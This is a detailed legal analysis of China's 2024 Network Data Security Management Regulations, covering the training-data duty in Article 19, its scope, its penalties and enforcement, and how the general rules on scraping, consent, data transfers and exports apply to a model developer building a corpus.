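# China's 2024 Network Data Security Management Regulations and their rules on AI training data

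## What the Regulations are, who drafted them and where they stand in Chinese law

The Network Data Security Management Regulations (网络数据安全管理条例, "the Regulations") set out in 64 articles how companies, public bodies and individuals in China must protect electronic data. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued them as Decree No. 790 on 24 September 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. They cover data of every kind, and only one sentence, Article 19, mentions artificial intelligence. It requires providers of generative AI services to keep their training data secure. Many of the other articles also apply to a company that gathers text from the web to train a model, because they cover almost anyone who handles data through a network.

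Most of the duties fall on the "network data handler". Article 62 of the State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024, English version) defines a handler as a person or organization that "independently determines the handling purpose and handling method". Network data are electronic data handled or generated through networks, and handling includes collecting, storing, using, disclosing and deleting them. An AI company that chooses to build a training set is therefore a handler. A contractor that labels examples on the company's instructions is not a handler for that job, because the Regulations treat its work as "entrusted handling". If two companies decide the purpose and method together, both are handlers.

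The Chinese "handler" corresponds to the "controller" in European data protection law, the party that makes the decisions, and not to the "processor", which follows instructions. English texts often obscure this. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on network data security management* (2024), the state news agency's announcement, uses the term "network data processors".

### The ladder of Chinese rules

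The Regulations are administrative regulations, which the State Council issues. They rank below laws, which come from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee and are subordinate only to the constitution. They rank above departmental rules, which come from ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. National standards add technical detail. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, only mandatory standards (GB) are binding in their field, but regulators and companies widely use recommended standards (GB/T) to judge compliance.

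The ranking comes from the Legislation Law, the statute on how Chinese authorities make rules. A departmental rule draws its authority from a law or from the State Council, so the CAC cannot use one to relax or contradict the State Council's decrees. Rank also determines which penalties a text can create. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, an administrative regulation can create any administrative penalty short of detention, including the closure of a business. Where no higher text provides for more, a departmental rule can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines.

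In 2023, the CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a departmental rule with its own provisions on training data. The State Council's Regulations, which rank higher, added one sentence on the subject a year later.

The rules on risk assessment follow the usual pattern, in which lower-ranking rules implement higher-ranking ones. Article 33 of the Regulations requires handlers of "important data" to assess the risks of their activities every year. Important data are data whose leak, alteration or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Liu (2026), in *三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》*, reported that the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry had published a departmental rule to implement this part of the Data Security Law and the Regulations, in force since 20 August 2026.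 The rule repeats the yearly duty and requires a new assessment when the security of the data changes significantly. It only encourages handlers of ordinary data to assess themselves at least once every three years. For the method, it refers assessors to national standards.

### The three parent laws and the new article on AI

Article 1 bases the Regulations on three laws in particular:

- The **Cybersecurity Law**, in force since 2017, governs the security of networks and the duties of those who run them, with stricter duties for critical infrastructure.
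- The **Data Security Law** of 2021 governs the handling of data in general and grades data by the harm that their loss or misuse could do.
- The **Personal Information Protection Law**, also of 2021, lays down when and how anyone may handle information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights such as access and deletion.

*健全数据安全法律制度 筑牢网络数据安全防线*, an official expert commentary by Jiang, the head of a state research centre on industrial information security, describes the Regulations as a supporting text that turns the parent laws' principles into workable detail. For example, the Regulations specify how a handler must ask for consent and what the handler may not do after a refusal. They set no fine of their own for breaches of some articles, including the general security duty in Article 9, and Article 58 refers these breaches to the parent laws.

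The Standing Committee has since amended one of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law, on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The amendment raised the top fine to 10 million yuan for breaches with especially grave consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. It also added Article 20, which Legal Daily's *以良法善治筑牢网络安全"法治基座* (2026) calls the first dedicated AI article in a Chinese law. Standing Committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for an AI article during the revision, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*.

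Article 20 treats training data as a resource to build up. In Cowhig's translation in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the state "advances the development of infrastructure such as training-data resources and computing power". The English summary in the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) gives the less clear "data-training resources", but the Chinese, 训练数据资源, means resources of training data. The article's first paragraph also commits the state to supporting basic research and algorithms, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Its second paragraph supports the use of AI in cybersecurity. Fang Yu, in the Legal Daily article *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革* (2026), classes the training-data clause under securing the supply of resources.

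Article 20, the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, gives companies no training-data duties beyond those in Article 19 of the Regulations. It addresses the state, and Legal 500 notes that it sets no detailed compliance obligations. Zou (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, argues that the amendment writes into statute the experience of earlier departmental rules, including the Interim Measures. This is true of the general principle of pursuing development and security together, but not of any particular duty. Article 19 cannot have been written to implement Article 20, since the Regulations are a year older than the amendment.

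### From the 2021 draft to the decree

The CAC published a draft on 14 November 2021, two weeks after the Personal Information Protection Law took effect. According to the notice published with the *网络数据安全管理条例（征求意见稿）* (2021), the CAC prepared it with other departments under the State Council's legislative plan for that year. The public could comment by email or post until 13 December.

Then almost three years went by. The State Council adopted the final text at its 40th executive meeting, on 30 August 2024, and Premier Li Qiang signed the decree on 24 September. The draft had 75 articles and the final text has 64, under the same nine chapter subjects in the same order. The changes that bear on training data are these:

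| Subject | CAC draft, 2021 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated access and collection | Article 17: assess the effect on network services and do not disrupt them; stop if the collection breaks the law or an industry convention, disrupts a service, or infringes intellectual property or other rights | Article 18: assess the effect on network services; do not illegally enter others' networks or disrupt services |
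| Unneeded or unconsented personal information that automated collection cannot avoid | Article 22: delete or anonymize within 15 working days; if that is too difficult, do nothing beyond storing and protecting it, and explain why | Article 24: delete or anonymize, with no fixed deadline; if that is technically too difficult, do nothing beyond storing and protecting it |
| Personal information on a large scale | Article 26: above 1 million people, all the duties for important data apply | Article 28: above 10 million people, two articles of those duties apply |
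| AI | Article 54: platforms that handle data with AI, virtual reality or deep synthesis must carry out a security assessment | No such article |
| Training data | Nothing | Article 19 |

The final text is mostly less strict on web scrapers than the draft. The most significant cut for rights holders is the second half of draft Article 17, which would have required scrapers to stop collecting, and to repair the damage, once the collection infringed someone's intellectual property. Draft Article 8 would also have banned copyright infringement in any data handling, but the final Article 8 does not include that ban. (DigiChina's English translation, *Online Data Security Management Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2021), widens "copyright" in draft Article 8 to "intellectual property rights".) Copyright law still applies to scrapers, but the final text has no provision that a publisher whose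 articles end up in a training set could cite as ordering the copying to stop.

Article 21 of the 2021 draft barred handlers from forcing people to consent for the sake of improving services or developing new products. The final text drops that clause and keeps only the general ban on obtaining consent by deception or coercion. The deletion looks more important now than it would have in 2021, because an AI company would give roughly the same reason for training on its users' conversations.

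The draft had no counterpart to Article 19 and did not mention training data. It mentioned AI in only two places. The first was Article 54, which set out a duty to conduct a "security assessment" (安全评估, which DigiChina translates as "risk assessment"). That duty applied only to internet platforms and depended on the technology they used, regardless of what data had gone into it. The second was the definition of important data, which listed research results in AI and other fields with a direct effect on national security or economic competitiveness.

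The dates help explain the gap, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a year after the draft. By the time the State Council adopted the Regulations, two departmental rules already dealt with training data: the rules on deep synthesis (the technology behind deepfakes), in effect from 2023, and the Interim Measures. Article 19 was most likely a late addition that raised an existing duty to a higher legal rank. The early official publicity fits that reading, since neither Xinhua's announcement nor Jiang's commentary mentions generative AI.

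### The nine chapters and the supervisors

Chapter I sets out the scope and principles. Chapter II contains the general duties, including Article 19, which falls between the article on automated collection and one on complaint channels. Chapters III to V cover personal information, important data and transfers abroad. Chapter VI covers online platforms and places extra duties on the largest. The last three chapters cover supervision, penalties and definitions.

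Several bodies share enforcement of the Regulations. Under Article 47, the CAC coordinates network data security and its supervision. The police and state security organs supervise within their own remits and pursue crimes against data security. The National Data Administration, which the 2021 draft did not mention because China only set it up in 2023, is responsible for security within its own data management work. Each region and department is responsible for the data it collects and generates. Under Article 48, industry regulators also inspect the data handlers in their fields, so a bank that builds a model is supervised by its financial regulator as well as the CAC.

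Under Article 50, inspectors may demand explanations, copy records, check how security measures work, and examine equipment. If they find a serious risk, Article 51 lets them require a handler to suspend a service. Article 52 requires the various authorities to coordinate and avoid duplicate inspections, which is sensible because so many of them can inspect the same handler.

### Zhuang Rongwen and the CAC

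Zhuang Rongwen was director of the CAC when it published the 2021 draft, and he signed the Interim Measures as director in 2023. The premier signed the Regulations, as their higher rank requires. Zhuang still holds the post. The Communist Party journal *Qiushi* listed him on 1 December 2026 as director of the CAC, director of the Party's Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. The CAC and the Office are in practice one organization, which was also a principal drafter of the amended Cybersecurity Law under its Party name, according to NPC Observer. The regulator that coordinates enforcement of the Regulations therefore helped draft both the Regulations and the latest version of a law that ranks above them.

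Zhuang's (2026) article *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* is about governing online content and mentions the Regulations once, in a list of laws and regulations that China has adopted. Zhuang gives more praise to the Interim Measures, calling them the world's first dedicated legislation on generative AI. He also warns that the rapid spread of large models increases the risk of "data poisoning", the planting of false or harmful material in training data. Article 19 of the Regulations addresses risks of this kind, but he does not connect the two.

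## Article 19: who must secure training data, and the penalty for failing

Article 19 requires network data handlers that provide generative AI services to strengthen the security management of training data and its handling, and to take effective measures to prevent and deal with network data security risks (closely paraphrased from the Chinese text).

Article 19 imposes this duty only on a company that provides generative AI services and is a network data handler, meaning that it decides for itself why and how to handle data. The general articles may still apply to a company that meets only one of these conditions.

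The duty covers the handling of training data as well as stored datasets. Handling under Article 62 runs from collection to deletion, so it includes crawling the web, sending files to a labelling contractor, training the model and disposing of an old dataset. It is less clear whether the duty extends to the finished model. Large models can memorize passages from their training data, and a model that gives a stranger someone's phone number has in effect leaked part of its training set. "Network data security risks" could include this kind of leak, but no article settles this.

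"Strengthen" implies a baseline, probably the general security duty in Article 9. That article requires every handler to have a management system and measures such as encryption, backups and access control to protect data from tampering, destruction, leaks, and illegal acquisition or use. Article 19 does not specify how much more a generative AI provider must do. Article 19's second duty applies both before and after something goes wrong, so a company with strong access controls but no way to find and remove poisoned records would still fall short.

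The Regulations do not define "network data security risks". If the term covers the risks listed in Article 9, it includes tampering, such as planting false records in a dataset, and illegal acquisition, such as stealing the dataset. It less clearly covers copyright infringement, bias and forbidden political content, because these concern where the data came from or what it contains. The Interim Measures address several of these subjects separately, which suggests that Article 19 has a narrower purpose.

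Article 19 has no size threshold, so a start-up with a few thousand fine-tuning examples has the same duty as a company that trains on much of the Chinese web. It sets no deadline and does not require companies to document their measures, report to the CAC or publish anything about their data.

### Does a "generative AI service" have to be public?

Article 62 defines eight terms, but not "generative AI services". The Interim Measures are the obvious source for a definition. Article 2 of the Measures defines them as services that use generative AI technology to provide text, images, audio, video or other generated content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines the technology as models and related techniques that can generate such content. It defines a provider as any organization or individual that uses the technology to provide the services, including through a programming interface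 (a channel through which other companies' software can use the model).

Article 2 of the Measures also exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China.

There is a good case for reading Article 19 the same way. The same regulator, the CAC, was behind both texts, and by 2024 "generative AI services" had an established meaning in Chinese regulation. Article 19 also repeats the phrase "training data handling activities" (训练数据处理活动) from Article 7 of the Measures, so its drafters very probably consulted the Measures.

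The first argument against this reading is that the Measures are a departmental rule, which cannot fix the meaning of a term in a State Council decree. Article 22 of the Measures also defines terms only as used "in these Measures", and the exclusion limits only the reach of the Measures without exempting anyone from other rules. Article 20 of the Regulations is stronger evidence, because it requires complaint channels only from handlers that provide products and services "to the public" (面向社会). The drafters put no such limit in Article 19.

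The description of what a generative service produces very likely carries over to Article 19, since nobody has proposed an alternative. It is much less certain that the limit to services offered to the public in mainland China also carries over. A regulator could reasonably argue from the text that Article 19 applies to a service offered only to business customers.

### Hard cases

| Case | Does Article 19 apply? | Basis |
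|---|---|---|
| A company runs a public chatbot in China on a model that it trained there | Yes | Text: it chose the training data and provides the service |
| A company's app calls another firm's model through an interface | Yes, but only for data that the company itself uses for training | Inference |
| A laboratory publishes a model's weights and offers no service | Probably not | Inference |
| A firm uses a model only internally | Probably not | Inference |
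| A vendor sells training sets and offers no AI service | No | Text: the vendor does not provide generative AI services |
| A foreign provider trains its model abroad and serves users in China | Only for certain handling of personal information about people in China | Text: Article 2 of the Regulations |
| A company trains its model in China and serves only users abroad | Yes, unless the definition in the Interim Measures carries over | Inference |

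Regulators already treat companies that build on someone else's model as offering a generative AI service. Under the Interim Measures, the provider of a model files it with the CAC, while an app that directly calls a filed model only has to register with the local CAC office. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), 611 services had completed filing and 306 apps or functions had completed registration by 1 November 2025. Most of the companies behind those apps have probably never seen the training data of the model they call, so Article 19 requires little of them. It requires more of a company that selects its customers' conversations to fine-tune the model. That company decides the purpose and method of processing, so it is the handler of that data even if the model's owner runs the training job.

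A laboratory that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, releases a file that others can run, which is not a service in ordinary language. The official questions and answers on the Interim Measures also describe services as the object of regulation. Both points suggest that the laboratory is not a provider, but Article 22 of the Measures leaves room for doubt because it covers provision through interfaces "and other means". A laboratory that also runs a chatbot or sells access to the model is clearly a provider.

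Article 19 leaves a gap for open-weight models. Suppose a laboratory only publishes a model's weights, and another company downloads them and opens a chatbot. The laboratory has no Article 19 duty to secure the original training data because it provides no service, and the company has none because it does not hold that data. The laboratory still has the general duty in Article 9.

The main argument that Article 19 does not cover an organization's internal model is that "providing services" normally implies an outside recipient. The case is less clear for a technology subsidiary that runs a model for its sister companies.

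The Interim Measures apply to foreign providers based on where their users are, while the Regulations apply mainly based on where the data is handled. The Regulations also cover handling abroad if it involves personal information about people in China and meets a test in the Personal Information Protection Law, such as having the purpose of offering those people products or services. If other handling abroad harms China's national security, public interests or the rights of its citizens and organizations, Article 2 provides only for liability "in accordance with the law". Article 19 therefore does not cover a foreign company that trains abroad on data without such personal information, even if its chatbot has users in China.

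China can still act against that company's service. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies to take technical measures against non-compliant services from abroad, which in practice means blocking them. Article 54 of the Regulations also allows "necessary measures" against overseas organizations whose data handling endangers national security or infringes Chinese citizens' personal information rights.

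### From a warning to the loss of a licence

Article 55 sets the penalties for breaches of Article 19. The CAC, the telecommunications regulator and the police can each apply it within their own remits. They first order the company to correct the problem, warn it and confiscate any illegal income, but they don't impose a fine at this stage.

The authorities fine a company up to 1 million yuan, with no minimum, if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. They may also suspend the relevant business, close the company for rectification, or revoke a permit or the business licence. They may fine the managers and other staff directly responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each. The Regulations do not define "serious" or explain how to calculate the income a company earns from badly secured training data. Confiscation of this income has no cap, so it could cost a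 successful service more than the fine.

The fines for breaching Article 19 are the lowest in the Regulations. Article 57, which covers several duties for important data, allows a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan at the first stage and up to 2 million later. Fines under the parent laws are much higher. According to Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026), a company can be fined 10 million yuan for serious breaches of the Cybersecurity Law or the Data Security Law, and 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue for serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law. A large leak of personal information from a training set would probably break one of these laws as well as Article 19, and the authorities would then have little reason to rely on the lower fine.

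Under Article 59, a company can receive a lighter penalty or none, in line with the Administrative Penalty Law, if it removes or reduces the harm on its own initiative. The same applies if it promptly corrects a minor breach that caused no harm, or a first breach that caused little harm.

Separately from these penalties, inspectors can suspend a risky service under Article 51 without first proving a breach. This may be the more serious threat to an AI company, since a month offline could easily cost it more than 1 million yuan.

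The Interim Measures have a weaker penalty clause, Article 21, which first refers the authorities to the penalties in laws and administrative regulations. If those set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the violation by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The clause creates no fines, confiscation or personal liability for managers. The suspension is open to challenge because a departmental rule cannot create a penalty of that kind. The CAC could argue, however, that the suspension is a corrective order.

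The Regulations therefore add a fine, confiscation, possible loss of a licence and fines for individuals, all with a secure legal basis. Because Article 21 of the Measures refers to administrative regulations, a breach of the Measures that also leaves training data insecure is now punishable under Article 55 of the Regulations. This does not cover every duty in the Measures. For example, a provider that trains on inaccurate but well-protected data has not clearly breached Article 19.

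### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

A search of published cases up to early December 2026 found no penalty that cites Article 19. This is weak evidence that none exists, because authorities publish only some of their cases and often omit names and amounts. The published cases show which rules the authorities prefer to use.

In the closest case, the police announced in September 2025 that they had penalized an unnamed company whose main business was supplying training data to AI developers. MLex's *Chinese tech firm supplying AI training data penalized for personal-data violations* (2025) reports that the company had not assessed the impact on personal information before it processed biometric data such as facial images. The police relied on the Personal Information Protection Law and ordered the company to correct its practices.

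Article 19 appeared in that announcement only as advice. Lifang & Partners' *Weekly News* (2025) reports a reminder that providers of generative AI services should strengthen the security management of training data and take effective measures against risks. The reminder repeats Article 19 almost word for word, but it was addressed to the vendor's potential customers. The vendor did not provide a generative AI service, so the police could not have used Article 19 against it on the facts they published. A monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊* (2025), compares unlawful training data to the "fruit of the poisonous tree", which could make all later processing unlawful too. This is the firm's view, and the announcement contained no such ruling.

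A few months earlier, on 30 April 2025, the CAC had announced a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025) lists the use of "illegal, unauthorized or untrue data" for training among six problems for the first phase. China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) adds that the campaign covered the use of information that infringes intellectual property or privacy rights. These problems mostly concern the source and accuracy of data, which Article 19 does not clearly cover. In practice the campaign concentrated on what users could see. China Daily reported that it focused mainly on deepfakes, voice cloning and missing labels, and that the authorities had removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and dealt with over 3,700 accounts.

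Shanghai's branch of the CAC ran its own campaign in 2025 and had local app stores remove 54 apps. It also penalized three websites that refused to correct their practices, which Bird & Bird describe as its first penalties under the Interim Measures. Five other sites were not penalized because they were first-time violators. Their problems included missing security assessments and a function for ghostwriting academic papers. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) links the campaign to the national one. Neither account mentions a penalty over training data.

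The Regulations are in use. On 16 January 2026 the Shanghai branch published eight model cases on data security, and Arnold & Porter list the Regulations among the laws that the cases interpret. None of the eight concerns AI training, but in one, an IT company received a warning and a fine for leaving a database open to the internet without encryption or access controls. Article 19 would have applied if the database had held a chatbot provider's training data.

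Cases against AI services in 2026 have continued to concern their output. In April the authorities acted against the video editor CapCut and two other services for failing to label AI-generated content. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the measures included orders to correct the violations, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) lists the legal basis as the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the rules on labelling.

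On 30 April 2026, the CAC announced a new four-month campaign that was more closely related to Article 19. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the campaign would examine the security of datasets used to train large models. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps removed or penalized, apparently in the same campaign. These totals come from an AI-written summary and do not show what inspectors found in any training set.

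The pattern probably exists because anyone with a phone can check whether a video has a label, but a regulator has to go inside a company to learn who can open its training files. When personal information is involved, the Personal Information Protection Law sets clearer duties and higher fines.

### Is Article 19 too vague to bind anyone?

Article 19 does not define which measures are "effective" or how much a company must strengthen its security. On this view, the article is closer to a policy statement than to a rule, and any penalty under it would depend on the regulator's discretion.

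The usual reply is that the article gives more detailed rules a legal basis, as is normal in Chinese legislation. More detailed texts did follow, including the recommended national standard GB/T 45652-2025 on the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data, which came out seven months after the decree. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the draft would require providers to strengthen their management of training data, clean and label it, and prevent poisoning and tampering.

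The reply is only partly convincing. The CAC was already regulating training data before Article 19 existed, so it did not need the article to write such rules. A general duty in a higher-ranking text also does not make a recommended standard on the same subject binding. In the introduction to its translation of a related standard, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and fast pace of model releases in China's AI industry.

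The order of penalties in Article 55 answers the objection better. Except in serious cases, the authorities can fine a company only after it has refused to correct a problem. They can identify the open database or the missing access control in the correction order, so the company learns what the duty requires before it risks a fine. The vagueness matters most in serious cases, where no prior refusal is needed. A large leak would be strong evidence that the measures were ineffective. Without an incident, a company that had followed the national standard would have a good defence, and one that had ignored it would have to show that its own measures worked.

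## The general data rules that apply when a training set is built

Most of a model developer's duties under the Regulations come from articles that do not mention AI. For example, a hypothetical developer in Hangzhou runs a public chatbot with 12 million registered users and is assembling a corpus for its next model from four sources: pages scraped from forums and news sites, its users' chat logs, customer-service transcripts from a data vendor, and fault records from power companies. It wants an engineering team in Singapore to work on the fault records. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the whole corpus secure, but not to check whether it may collect, reuse, buy or export any of it. The general articles and the parent laws govern those questions.

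### Scraped pages

Under Article 18, a handler that collects data with automated tools must assess the effect on network services. The handler must not illegally enter other people's networks or disrupt the normal operation of their services. For a crawler, this mostly concerns how many requests it sends per second and whether it bypasses a login page. The article does not require a written assessment, but a developer without one would struggle to show an inspector that it had done the assessment.

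Latham & Watkins' *China Clarifies Privacy and Data Security Requirements* (2025) describes Article 18 as also requiring that scraping comply with Chinese law in general, but the text of Article 18 is narrower. Article 8 separately bans stealing data or obtaining it by other illegal means, though other laws determine whether copying a public page is illegal. 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, point to two of these laws. Large-scale scraping can be unfair competition if it substantially replaces the original platform's service or free-rides on its data. Loading copyrighted works onto a server for training may well infringe the right of reproduction.

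Li Mingxuan (2025), in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用*, argues that the market cannot supply licences at this scale, because there are too many rights holders and their data are hard to trace once used. Li would therefore let developers train on such data without permission. This is a proposal for how the law should treat scraping, so developers cannot yet rely on it.

Article 24 requires a handler to delete or anonymize personal information that it could not avoid collecting through automated means such as a crawler, if it does not need the information or lacks the legally required consent. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, information is anonymized only if nobody can identify the person from it or restore the original. Replacing a forum username with a number is not enough if the post still gives the writer's employer, town and illness.

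Developers do not have to remove all personal information collected from public pages. The Personal Information Protection Law allows handlers to use lawfully public information within a "reasonable" scope without consent, unless the person objects or the use would significantly affect their rights. The premier's name is necessary in training data, but a mobile number from a ten-year-old classified advertisement is not. Most personal information on the web falls between these examples, and neither the law nor the Regulations specifies which of it may be used for training. Wang Wanqing (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, favours open use of public personal data but finds the permitted scope of scraping unclear. Wang recommends that developers assess the legitimacy and likely impact of a crawl before they start, and that they seek access through an authorized interface instead where a platform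 has a competitive interest in the data.

Article 24 has an exception for cases where deletion or anonymization is technically difficult. The handler may then keep the information, but must stop doing anything with it beyond storing and protecting it. Developers therefore cannot train on data they are unable to clean, though they could easily misread the exception as permission to use a corpus that is too big to clean.

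### The users' chat logs

The developer originally collected its users' messages in order to answer them. Training a new model is a different purpose, and Article 22 requires fresh consent when the purpose, method or type of handling changes. If the original consent already covered training, the developer still faces the article's rule on necessity. In the Chinese text, a handler that relies on consent may collect only the personal information it needs to provide its product or service. (The English translation on the website AppInChina garbles this rule by turning necessity into a condition for the ban on deception.)

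A chatbot can answer a user's question without training on past conversations, which weakens the argument that improving the model is part of providing the service. This matters because the Personal Information Protection Law forbids a company to refuse service to someone who withholds consent, unless handling their personal information is necessary for the service. The safest course is to let users choose whether their conversations are used for training. Under Article 22 of the Regulations, the developer may not keep asking users who have clearly refused.

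Article 22 requires separate consent for sensitive information, including biometrics, religious beliefs, health, financial accounts and a person's movements. Article 62 defines separate consent as specific, explicit consent to a particular kind of handling, so a general tick-box at registration is not enough. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must consent.

These rules are easier to apply to a form with a "medical history" box than to a chatbot, where users can bring up their symptoms at any point. The developer can ask for separate consent to train on health conversations, or try to remove them before training. Neither approach covers other people's data, such as a colleague's CV that a user pastes in. The user cannot consent for the colleague, and the developer has no practical way to ask the colleague, so it should remove or anonymize those details before training.

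### The purchased transcripts

Article 12 applies when one handler provides personal information or important data to another, or entrusts another with handling them. The two sides must agree, by contract or similar means, on the purpose, method and scope of the handling and on the recipient's security duties. The provider must supervise how the recipient performs those duties. Records of the transfer must be kept for at least three years.

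The vendor that sells the transcripts must therefore supervise the developer that buys them. The developer must protect the data and keep to the agreed purpose. If the contract allows it to use the transcripts only to test a customer-service product, training a general model on them would breach Article 12. If the developer then sends the transcripts to a labelling firm, it must supervise that firm.

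Article 12 does not require a developer that buys training data to investigate how the vendor obtained it, although this is what the developer most needs to know. The Personal Information Protection Law gives the initial responsibility to the vendor, which must tell individuals who the recipient of their information will be and obtain their separate consent. The developer would still be unwise to rely on the vendor's word, because without that consent it holds personal information that it has no clear right to use. Article 12 does not apply to purchases of data that contains no personal information or important data, such as a licensed collection of novels. Ordinary contract and copyright law govern those purchases.

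### The fault records and the team in Singapore

The developer must first find out whether the power companies' records are important data. Under Article 29, national and local authorities draw up catalogues of important data, and handlers must identify and report any they hold. The authorities then notify the handler or publish their decision. Article 62 allows data to become important through their precision and scale. Fault records from a single substation may be harmless, but an attacker could use ten years of records from a whole province to find where the grid is weakest.

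Song Yanmin (2026) argues in *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径* that China's data grading system suits traditional structured data, but that there is no clear standard for grading the huge mixed collections of text, images and sound that generative models use. A file of maintenance notes, for example, might contain a few sensitive lines among thousands of trivial ones, and the Regulations do not specify whether the developer must treat the whole file as important.

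If the authorities confirm that the records are important data, several duties follow:

- Article 30 requires the developer to set up a data security body and appoint a security officer from its senior management. The officer must have relevant expertise and may report directly to the authorities. For certain kinds and amounts of important data, the developer must also check the backgrounds of the officer and other key staff.
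- Article 31 requires a risk assessment before the developer shares the records, entrusts them to someone else or handles them jointly. It covers the need for the transfer, the recipient's record of compliance, the contract, and the possible harm from a leak.
- Article 33 requires the developer to report its annual risk assessment to the provincial authorities or higher. The report describes the kinds, amount and location of the data, the security measures, any incidents and any exports, but does not include the data themselves. If the handling could endanger national security, the authorities must order the developer to fix the problem or stop.

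Articles 30 and 32 apply even if the fault records turn out to be ordinary, because Article 28 extends them to anyone who handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, and the chatbot has 12 million users. The threshold includes everyone whose personal information is handled, not just customers, so a start-up with few users could cross it with a large enough web crawl. It is unclear how a company should count the people named in a crawl.

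Article 32 requires a handler that merges, divides, dissolves or goes bankrupt to protect its data and tell the authorities what will happen to the data and who will receive it. A failing chatbot company could do this for its users' data without much difficulty. Latham & Watkins question how a company with no important data could comply with Article 32, but they describe it as the risk assessment before sharing. That assessment is in Article 31, which Article 28 does not import. Jiang's commentary mentions only Article 30 when it explains the 10-million rule, which suggests that the rule was mainly meant to require the officer and the security body.

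Under Article 37, the developer needs a security assessment organized by the CAC to send important data to Singapore. Keeping the files in Hangzhou and giving the Singapore team a login also requires one, because the CAC's filing guide treats access from abroad as an export. Under Article 38, the developer must then keep to the purpose, scope and amount of data stated in the approved assessment. Permission to build a fault-detection model, for example, would not cover adding the records to a general chatbot's corpus.

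Article 37 partly helps companies that are unsure whether their data are important. A developer does not have to apply for an export assessment for important data if it has identified and reported its data as the rules require and no authority has notified it or announced that the data are important. A developer that never checked its data cannot safely rely on this article.

Personal information in the records, such as engineers' names, needs a separate legal basis for export. Article 35 allows export through a CAC security assessment, certification or a standard contract, and lists exceptions such as emergencies, staff management and contracts with the person concerned. Model training does not clearly fit any of these exceptions. Latham & Watkins note a separate exemption for exports covering fewer than 100,000 people since the start of the year, which would probably cover the engineers.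 Under Article 36, a treaty can set different conditions.

Article 13 requires a national security review of data handling that affects or may affect national security. It refers to other national rules for the procedure and sets no threshold. A cautious developer would, for example, ask the authorities before training on detailed grid records with a foreign team.

If the developer obtained the records while providing a service to the power companies, it probably first needs their consent to train a model on the data. Grid operators are likely to count as critical infrastructure operators, and Article 16 forbids their service providers to retain or use data, or analyse it across sources, without the client's consent. A maintenance contract alone does not allow the contractor to use the data for training.

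### What each breach can cost

Penalties depend on which article the developer breaks, and the results are uneven.

| Breach | Penalty clause | Company fine at the first stage | Company fine after a refusal to correct, or in serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 16, 18 and 22: transfers, clients' data, scraping, consent | Article 55 | None | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Article 13: no national security review | Article 56 | Optional, 100,000 to 1 million yuan | 1 million to 10 million yuan |
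| Reporting duty in Article 29; officer's qualifications and background checks in Article 30; Articles 31 and 32 | Article 57 | Optional, 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
| Articles 24, 33, 35, 37 and 38: deletion, annual assessment, exports | Article 58 | Set by the parent laws | Set by the parent laws |

The first-stage fines in Articles 56 and 57 are optional in the Chinese text, but the AppInChina translation makes them sound automatic. In serious cases, Articles 55, 56 and 57 also allow the authorities to suspend the business or revoke its licence, and Article 56 allows them to fine a responsible manager up to 1 million yuan.

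Breaches for which the Regulations set no fine can carry the largest fines, because Article 58 refers them to other laws. Failing to delete scraped personal information under Article 24 falls under the Personal Information Protection Law, and exporting important data without an assessment falls under the Data Security Law. Both laws allow much higher fines than Article 57. A developer that trains on chat logs without consent cannot rely on the lower maximum fine in Article 55 either, because such training usually also breaches the Personal Information Protection Law.

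### Does a duty to delete reach the trained model?

Article 24 requires a developer to delete or anonymize a user's personal information when the user closes their account. The user's chat logs are easy enough to find. If the developer has already trained a model on those chats, their influence on the model is harder to locate because training has spread it over billions of weights.

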